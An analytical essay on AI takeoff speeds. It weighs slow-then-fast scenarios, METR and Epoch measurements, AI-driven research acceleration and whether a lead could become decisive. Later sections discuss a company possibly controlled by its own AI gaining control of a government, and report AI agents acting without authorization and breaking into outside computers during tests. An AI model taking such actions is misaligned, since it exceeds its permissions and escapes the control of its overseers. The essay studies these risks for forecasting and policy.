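Smooth progress isn't reassuring either. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimeter away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. Neither of Raemon's pairs of terms has a word for a takeoff that is smooth for years and then sharp. One of six possible futures listed in the discussion of his post is like this, with AI improving fairly smoothly as developers scale it up, until self-improvement suddenly changes the shape of the curve.

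Other people in the discussion wanted to replace the single word with a list of separate questions:

- How long is it from the first AI able to transform the world to AI that is far better than people at almost everything?
- How long is it from the first huge effects on the world to AI of that kind?
- Does better software drive the takeoff alone, or does it need more chips and energy?
- Does progress come in many small steps or a few large ones?
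- Can people predict the pace?
- Can developers build AI at any level of ability they choose, or does it skip some levels?

Another participant would have added how fast AI improves compared with people, who might learn from AI and partly keep up.

In the invented example, the answer to the opening question is about four years if the AI that doubles output counts as able to transform the world, or a week if only the system that leaps counts.

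Raemon and a reader of his post also wanted to keep the speed of a takeoff separate from its date. Christiano's test mixes them, because an early enough superintelligence leaves no time for a four-year doubling, even if AI improves smoothly.

### Where do the phases begin and end?

Bostrom times a takeoff from the point when AI reaches human level, but AI passes different human abilities at different times. If "human level" means matching an ordinary programmer, the takeoff in the example might start nine months earlier than if it means matching the best scientists, which would turn a fast takeoff into a moderate one. Forecasters who expect AGI within a year or two often have an undemanding definition in mind, which makes the takeoffs they predict look longer.

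Dating takeoff from when AI begins to improve AI doesn't help much, because feedback too weak to count as takeoff has existed for a long time. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend a couple of minutes a day searching, or about 0.5% of their working time, the faster engine saves 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast.

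Christiano expected that AI would at some point make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count as such a doubling if an old-fashioned algorithm laid out a better chip, and researchers with that chip could write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it would count only if the entire field moved twice as fast, with every real bottleneck included. This test is clear in principle, but applying it requires estimating how fast the field would have moved without AI.

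It also matters whether a change inside a laboratory counts before the rest of the world sees it. Suppose a laboratory improves its AI by 10% a month and releases a new version once a year. Its staff see steady progress, while its customers see a threefold jump every year. Christiano expected AI's usefulness to rise smoothly, in steps whose size would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release it.

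A laboratory could also make a leap in AI capability that nobody outside sees. Yudkowsky expected the most advanced prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. The leap may not show up in revenue either, because a laboratory that uses its best AI for its own research earns nothing from it at the time.

The switch in the invented example could therefore be dated to the end of year four, when the system starts to improve itself, or to 18 months later, when output starts to reflect this. Someone studying the safety of laboratories would care about the earlier date, while someone studying wages might not notice anything until the later one.

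### When is a difference one of kind?

A slow-then-fast takeoff needs a new mechanism as well as more speed, but a tiny quantitative change in an existing mechanism can have the same effects as a new one. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear chain reaction, where the same physics can produce either decline or growth. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times as large, they grow to about 22 billion.

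Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the gap might be only a month, or an hour.

*takes on takeoff*, a post about why sudden changes in AI matter for safety, describes several ways such a change could happen. Someone might invent a new technique or get an old idea to work for the first time. A known technique that fails in small systems might start to work in large ones. Or a model might gain more of something it already has until it passes a threshold and behaves very differently, with little change to its internal structure. In that last case, some of what researchers had learned about the earlier model might still hold.

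Only the new technique is plainly a new mechanism. For the other cases, a workable test is whether progress would slow without the supposed new cause. If a laboratory took its AI off research and progress returned to its old pace, the AI's research was driving the fast phase. If the laboratory had sped up by buying chips, taking the AI away would change little. When people and AI share the work, the answer will be a matter of degree. Even Christiano expected the pace to change fairly quickly around the time AI's fast-growing contribution overtakes people's.

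### Different futures with the same past

A gradual takeoff and a slow-then-fast one can have the same first phase. Observations that are equally likely under both theories don't favor either, so four years of 19% growth would be strong evidence against the usual fast takeoff but no evidence about whether growth would speed up in the fifth. To tell the two apart before growth speeds up, researchers would have to study what might cause the speedup, for example by measuring what share of the research AI systems can do or how quickly easy improvements run out.

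Christiano made a related criticism of the usual fast takeoff scenario. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's model seemed to predict crazy things at the end and nothing unusual beforehand, so Christiano couldn't tell what it ruled out. He said Yudkowsky had to state some of his expectations in advance if he wanted credit when events surprised other people.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a bet. Christiano predicted that income from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky offered to take "literally anything else but that", which Christiano thought would be hard to turn into a fair bet. Yudkowsky's main prediction was also hard to bet on, because he could not win until the world ended.

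In later comments, Christiano quantified the criticism. Suppose the fast view implies that general AI systems will earn between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before the takeoff, with each tenfold range equally likely. If they reach $1 billion a year without a takeoff, a third of the possibilities have been ruled out, and the odds should shift by a factor of 1.5 toward a gradual takeoff. At $100 billion, two-thirds have been ruled out, and the total shift is a factor of 3.

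Byrnes gave the best reply, that a belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about this revenue. Similarly, the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and nobody counts that against the law. People who expect a fast takeoff will have opinions about how much ordinary AI can earn, but they base them on other facts, such as the size of the translation industry. Byrnes also thought it had been obvious for decades that ordinary AI could earn a billion dollars a year.

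Christiano answered that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff for the world must also predict that earlier AI won't transform it. Otherwise the takeoff would be slow, whatever happened later. Rising revenue must therefore count against a fast takeoff at some point, even if only between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

Each of them is right about a different claim. Byrnes's reply works for the claim that a future kind of AI will improve very fast once somebody invents it, but not for the usual fast takeoff story as a whole, which also says the world will be close to normal until then. Yudkowsky accepted a limit of this kind. When Christiano described a future with trillions of dollars going into AI and perhaps trillions in revenue, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

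Christiano's charge about revenue does not apply to a slow-then-fast takeoff, which predicts large revenue before the switch. But because the scenario begins with gradual progress, continued gradual progress can never refute it unless its supporters say when the switch should have come.

### What would a full specification state?

A testable claim about slow-then-fast takeoff needs a measure of progress and a growth rate for the first phase. It also needs a trigger for the switch and a mechanism that drives growth afterwards, since the same event could start more than one feedback loop. The second phase needs its own growth rate and a ceiling where it ends. Without a ceiling, a burst of progress that stops after a threefold gain would count as the same scenario as one that leads to superintelligence. Finally, the claim needs to include what evidence would refute it.

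The table shows scores for Rice's note on Issawiki, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, and the gradual takeoff that Christiano described in 2018 and discussed with Yudkowsky in 2021. Each part gets one point if it is clear and half a point if it is vague or incomplete.

| Part | Rice's note | AI 2027 forecast | Christiano's gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | None (0) | Speed of AI software research (1) | World output (1) |
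| First-phase rate | "Soft", with no number (0) | 5 times the usual speed at the first milestone, but little about the years before (½) | At least one doubling in four years (1) |
| Trigger | An unnamed threshold near human generality (½) | AI takes over coding, then all AI research (1) | None needed (1) |
| Mechanism | None given (0) | AI improves AI software (1) | Steadily better AI does more of the work and research (1) |
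| Second-phase rate | "Hard", with no number (0) | 25, 250 and then 2,000 times the usual speed (1) | Output doubles within a year (1) |
| Ceiling | None (0) | None beyond the last milestone (0) | None (0) |
| What would refute it | Nothing stated (0) | Hardly any date, but some measurements could (½) | A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it (1) |
| Total | ½ | 5 | 6 |

Rice's low score is not a criticism of him, because he was jotting down a scenario he had been wondering about. He even listed Kokotajlo's post on GDP as further reading. A high score doesn't make a scenario likely, since a complete forecast can still be wrong.

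The AI 2027 forecast loses half a point because its range of dates for superintelligence is so wide that almost no arrival date would contradict it. The speed-ups it predicts are easier to check. It predicts that research at a leading company will go 5 times as fast once AI can do all the coding there, so it would look badly wrong if research went only 1.5 times as fast.

Christiano scores highest partly because a takeoff with no switch from slow to fast leaves less to specify. He expected AI to double the speed of AI research, then perhaps double it again in six months and then again in another three. He said he would also be wrong if a human gatekeeper held research back so much that the first doubling never came. But he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research and then one day became willing. That would be a slow-then-fast takeoff with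 an easily dated trigger, such as the repeal of a ban.

The invented example could earn all seven points if it were expanded as follows. World output grows by 19 to 25% a year for at least four years, while the leading laboratory's AI software doubles in efficiency about once a year. The switch from slow to fast takeoff comes when AI takes over every research task except final approval and begins improving its own software. The doubling time then falls to about half a day, and the gains stop after a week, when the software is roughly 16,000 times as efficient as it was before the switch. If AI has done all the research for three months and the doubling time is still longer than a month, the claim is false.

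## Do measurements of AI progress show a change of phase?

Measurements would show a change of phase if AI's own research caused a lasting speedup in AI progress. Public data up to December 2026 show one clear speedup, in 2024, but AI was doing too little research then to have caused it. A second speedup may have begun at Anthropic in late 2025, and AI probably caused most of it.

A speedup doesn't prove that AI progress has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. In this model, the number can pass 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1.

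### METR's time horizons

METR gives AI systems tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks while being timed. For each system, it fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve gives a 50% chance of success.

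*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) repeated the measurement in January with more long tasks and found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Tadepalli quotes 95% intervals of 162 to 223 days for the period since 2019 and 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023, so the speedup is unlikely to be noise. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's older set had given 165 days for the period since 2023.

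Part of the speedup could come from the scale used to measure time horizons. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's January table lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The leading models therefore passed through the easier range between those dates.

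But the horizon kept growing quickly. It reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. Even if the Opus 4.5 value was inflated by the full 20%, the doubling time would be about 130 days.

The growth rate is also more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than measured.

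Since May 2026, METR has warned that its existing tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March, had already scored "at least 16 hours". The measure therefore became unreliable for detecting a further speedup at a time when one may have been under way.

METR's next update, in November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.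 The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI would need this kind of judgment for the last step of automating research.

### The Capabilities Index and cyber tasks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, so it can keep rising after models master any single test. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows one speed-up in 2024 and a steady pace since.

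A steady rise in the score could still hide faster progress, because each point does not necessarily represent the same amount of progress. One more point for a model that can run experiments may be worth more to a laboratory than one more point for a model that can only finish lines of code. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on cyber tasks. It also calculated that METR's horizon at 80% success was doubling every 4.2 months. Cyber tasks suit today's training methods because it is usually clear whether an attack on a test system worked. Rapid gains in cyber could come from that advantage, or from more training on similar tasks, without any change in the pace of AI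 research.

### Why did progress speed up in 2024?

AI research by AI is a poor explanation for the 2024 break. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that as late as February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. An influential 2025 study found that it slowed them down.

More computing power doesn't explain the break by itself either. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and steady growth in an input shouldn't cause a sudden change in the output.

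A better explanation is that developers began to use computing power differently. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. They learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power.

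Suppose a laboratory's total computing power quadruples every year, and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Computing power for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, while the total grows 16-fold. After that, the share can at most double again, so most further growth has to come from the total. This would produce several years of unusually fast progress without any feedback loop.

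The dates match only roughly, since Epoch AI's break comes five months before o1. But a date estimated from scattered model releases could easily be off by that much. The predicted slowdown had not appeared in Epoch AI's index by September 2026. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or another cause of progress was taking over from it.

### How much research does AI do?

Most figures on AI's share of AI research come from the companies developing it. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August. Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, and The Indian Express quotes more recent estimates that Anthropic's staff gave METR.

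| Self-reported measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| How often Claude makes better research decisions than people | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
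| Productivity gain estimated by Anthropic's staff | About 4-fold with Claude Mythos Preview, about 12-fold with the best internal model by autumn 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power spent on running AI to write code | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

According to Tadepalli, Anthropic measured AI's share of its model research by sorting the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't check them because it published only totals. People supervise the work that Claude leads.

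If 26% of research were fully automated and nothing could replace the rest, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast, according to the formula for bottleneck tasks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the limit would be about 1.8 times. AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, so the real speedup could be higher.

The productivity estimates are weaker evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk was low, and concluded that the survey was weak evidence either way. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even accurate answers would measure only how much faster people do their own work, but research also depends on experiments.

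OpenAI made a broader claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and choose what to study. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

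*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a rare outside test in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The AI did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failures are consistent with METR's finding that judgment lags behind coding.

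### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence for a change of phase comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the 11-week investigation behind the claim that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, the scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not begun to grow faster, which rules out one rival explanation.

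*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, a rough estimate is that progress would fall to about 1.2 times the old pace if Anthropic stopped using AI for research. Losing most of the extra speed in this way would be expected if a switch had occurred.

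The size of the speedup is much less certain than the interval suggests. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Anthropic may therefore have been partly catching up with its rivals. Most of the tests have clear answers, so they may overstate progress on harder and messier work.

It is also unclear whether the change of pace is lasting. Zvi points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one model brings an extra 13. Scores rise by 28 points that year, almost twice the usual amount, but by only 15 the next. The case for a lasting change depends on unreleased models, whose scores show fast progress continuing after the jump.

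METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, arguing that details of the speedup would help others go faster. In his reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

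Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. METR's central estimate is consistent with this, because 80% of the acceleration amounts to a speedup of about 1.7x. Anthropic had itself estimated total speedups of at least 1.5x and about 1.7x in two documents published with new models. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. The dispute is partly about where the threshold lies, since a speedup that is nearly twofold and growing can fall on either side of it.

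### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to work out whether the loop was already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

They assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes AI software 1% more efficient, which means the returns to software research, r, equal 1. From the relation between computing power and test results, they estimate that 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must add more than 1% to research effort, so a full point must add more than 15%.

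To estimate the real figure, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity over roughly this range, which works out to 9% a point. The economists think the staff were very likely too optimistic, but even 9% is less than the loop needs. They add that the return per point has probably been rising.

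This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about r. The economists assumed that software efficiency and research effort were both tripling every year, but one estimate they cite is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below their own estimate of 9%. But r could also be lower than they assumed, because OpenAI's 100-fold increase in AI coding suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. A lower r would raise the threshold.

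More recent figures also suggest that the 9% is out of date. The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported was twice what they had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. At the original threshold of 15% a point, productivity doubles every five points. The recent return was therefore above that threshold if the best internal model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5. But this assumes that the staff's estimates are accurate and treats an engineer's productivity as the whole of research effort.

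Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, or one that fades because AI helps most with improvements that have a low limit. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. A few such gains in a row could speed up a laboratory's progress for a year and then run out.

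### Does the progress carry over to real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam says he thinks the best-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do. He compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, where the time horizons are much shorter than the charts imply. OpenAI's horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam had already described OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in September, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*

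Naam's data come from real work, while METR's tests have clear goals and a program that checks the answers. But people choose which tasks to give an AI, and they give it messier work as it improves, so its measured success can stay flat while its ability grows. Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI, so Naam uses little or no data from it and doesn't directly contradict METR's finding for Anthropic. The data he uses from OpenAI and Google are self-reported, like the figures he criticizes.

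Naam and METR could both be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own software, from broad ones, which raise economic output. This self-improvement loop requires only the narrow abilities, so AI research could accelerate while most other work hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, mainly in fields where answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

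In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on where the trends might lead. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The paper matters partly because some leading critics of AI development signed it alongside people who run that development. It adds little evidence of a change of phase, because extending an existing trend can't show that the trend has changed.

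### A slow phase, or an economy that lags behind?

By Christiano's test, the slow phase has not begun. World output is growing by about 3% a year, far below the 19% needed.

Firms are adopting AI quickly by ordinary standards, but with little visible effect. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports Census figures showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise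 their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years.

Even in software, much of the gain from AI doesn't reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, September 2026).

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July 2026. In September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion. If both figures are right, the two companies' combined annualized revenue equals around 0.1% of world output.

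Revenue growth is speeding up too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He attributes the trend largely to a changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, much as in Hanson's growth modes. The mix doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic's own growth also sped up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at about 80-fold annualized in the first quarter of 2026.

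So far the economy has behaved more as Yudkowsky expected than as Christiano did. AI systems can find flaws in computer networks and write most of a laboratory's code, while economic growth remains in its usual range. But the usual fast takeoff scenario also requires earlier AI to have little impact outside a few fields, and AI's revenue is becoming hard to reconcile with that. By Christiano's arithmetic, revenue of $100 billion a year should shift the odds by a factor of 3 toward a gradual takeoff. That amount is still far below the trillions that Yudkowsky thought his view ruled out.

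A slow phase could still begin before any fast one. In the simple sum of human and AI output, takeoff was fast by Christiano's test if AI's output grew more than about 3.2-fold a year. AI revenue grew at almost exactly that rate in 2024 and much faster in 2025. If it kept growing 4.7-fold a year from 0.1% of world output, it would match the rest of the economy in about four and a half years, and the takeoff would be fast. Revenue is only a rough stand-in for output, though, and companies rarely keep growing that quickly once they are large.

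## How far would the slow phase prepare people for the fast one?

A long slow phase would give people years to study AI, pass laws and build defenses. How much this would help them later depends on how closely the AI after the switch resembles the AI before it.

Christiano's 2018 essay gives several reasons why takeoff speed matters. In a slow takeoff, he expected people to see well in advance that AI would transform the world and to have some time to try different approaches to safety. Policy-makers would also have time to understand AI and respond. In a fast takeoff, the first developer would have a massive advantage over everyone else, and so great freedom in how to use its AI. In a slow one, a group couldn't take any pivotal action if it used its AI only in very restricted ways, because its rivals' AI would be nearly as good.

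On Issawiki, Rice asked which of these points would hold if a slow takeoff turned fast. The table shows his answers, followed by how each point applies to two possible causes of the switch.

| Christiano's point | Rice's verdict | If AI takes over all AI research | If a new kind of AI appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance is obvious in advance | True | True | True, though people may be watching the wrong kind of AI |
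| There is time to try safety methods | Not necessarily | True for the first systems after the switch | Doubtful, because the methods may not fit |
| Policy-makers can respond | Probably true | True if laws cover AI used inside laboratories | Less likely if laws describe the older kind |
| The first developer gains a massive advantage | True | Depends on the lead and the length of the fast phase | True until rivals copy the method |
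| Rivals have AI that is nearly as good | Not necessarily | True at the switch, perhaps not for long | False at first |

Rice gave reasons only for the two "not necessarily" verdicts. The first verdict hardly needs a reason, since nobody could overlook a transformed economy, and Drexler expected AI to become strategically decisive before the switch.

### Which preparations would carry over?

Rice had two reasons to doubt that safety methods for narrow AI would carry over to general AI. General AI might be too different for the same methods to work, or it might be harder to align simply because it understands more.

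If the switch comes when AI takes over the last research tasks, the first system to do so will probably be only slightly better than the one before, so a laboratory could use its existing tests and monitoring on the first day. In the expanded version of the invented example, the software would be 16,000 times as efficient by the end of the week, and nobody would have tried those methods on anything like it. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. A single badly aligned system could also corrupt every system after it. He expects self-improvement to speed up AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety research or a company's own deliberations.

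Some developers hope to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay on OpenAI's strategy, describes using GPT-5 to align GPT-6, for instance. The steps between generations must be small enough that the older model can help check the newer one. The work also takes time, and the laboratory in the example would have half a day for each doubling.

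A new kind of AI would be harder to prepare for. The essay quotes the safety researcher Jan Leike, who argued that language models are easier to align than AI trained from scratch in games, because they have already learned a great deal about what people value. Byrnes's brain-like AI would have to learn all of this from the start, so years of safety work on language models might depend on an advantage that their successor lacks.

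Laws may carry over better than technical methods, because a law doesn't have to depend on how a system works. Ord suggests, among other things, limits on how much AI's abilities may grow in a month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. Governments could pass such rules during the slow phase, ready for the switch. But a law that covers only products on sale would miss a system that a laboratory uses for its own research, and one that covers only large training runs would miss Byrnes's AI if he is right about how little computing power it needs.

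Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the less they should worry about getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should work on influencing governments and companies. A slow-then-fast takeoff would require both kinds of work. People would have years to influence governments, but the safety methods for the AI after the switch to the fast phase might still have to work the first time.

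### Would a small lead become decisive?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could become able to dominate the world even without a sudden leap. He started from Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance of one project gaining that ability at 30% or more.

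His argument starts with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. On that guess, a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough.

Leads of that size are common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep one. In his model, every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the largest number of secret ideas is ahead of each rival, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

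Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 30 secret ideas is three years ahead if its rivals gain ten ideas a year, but less than four months ahead if they gain 100 a year.

He compares two rival projects to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars and shrinks the gap in seconds. When 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been in the 20th century to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year one.

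Ord warns that self-improvement widens the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, but this assumes that the rival stays the same number of months behind.

During the slow phase of a slow-then-fast takeoff, companies publish papers, sell products and lose staff to one another, so a lead in time tends to shrink. After the switch to the fast phase, the leader's own AI could make most of the discoveries inside the laboratory, where rivals can't see them. Any remaining lead would then last longer and matter more. Rice's claim that the first developer gains a massive advantage is therefore plausible even if rivals were close behind for years, provided the fast phase is short compared with the lead.

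Imitation could keep a rival competitive through a fast phase of two years, but it would hardly help in one that lasted a week. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories couldn't follow the Americans. These laboratories learn from the outputs of American models, from published techniques and from knowing which ideas work.

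The Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could use what its spies had learned about the atomic bomb, but a rival that stole a finished AI system could run it the same day if it had enough chips. The Manhattan Project is therefore a poor guide to how long secrecy would protect a leader in AI. A rival with only the source code, though, might still need months to learn to use it as well as the people who wrote it.

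Critics also argued that secrecy would cost the leader money, and that it would fall behind projects that sold their AI and bought more chips with the revenue. Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies can cover losses for years, as Google's parent company did for DeepMind. A company can also sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works. Revenue would matter little anyway if the fast phase were too short for much of it to come in.

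Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo had imagined a company, probably one already controlled by its own AI, gaining control of a government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. He still thought a single company could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

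If a new kind of AI causes the switch, months are a poor measure of the lead, because rivals may be working on something else. They might also catch up quickly. Byrnes expects the method to be simple enough to run on one graphics card, which would make it easy to copy once it leaked.

### What would early incidents teach?

People would also learn from whatever went wrong during the slow phase. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had acted without authorization and broken into other organizations' computers during tests. Both companies paused some of their work and tightened their controls.

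Siegler (2026) writes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August the leading companies almost seemed to be racing under a yellow flag, which in Formula One means drivers must slow down and may not overtake. No formal agreement required this, but the White House was planning to vet leading models before their general release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body to test them across the industry.

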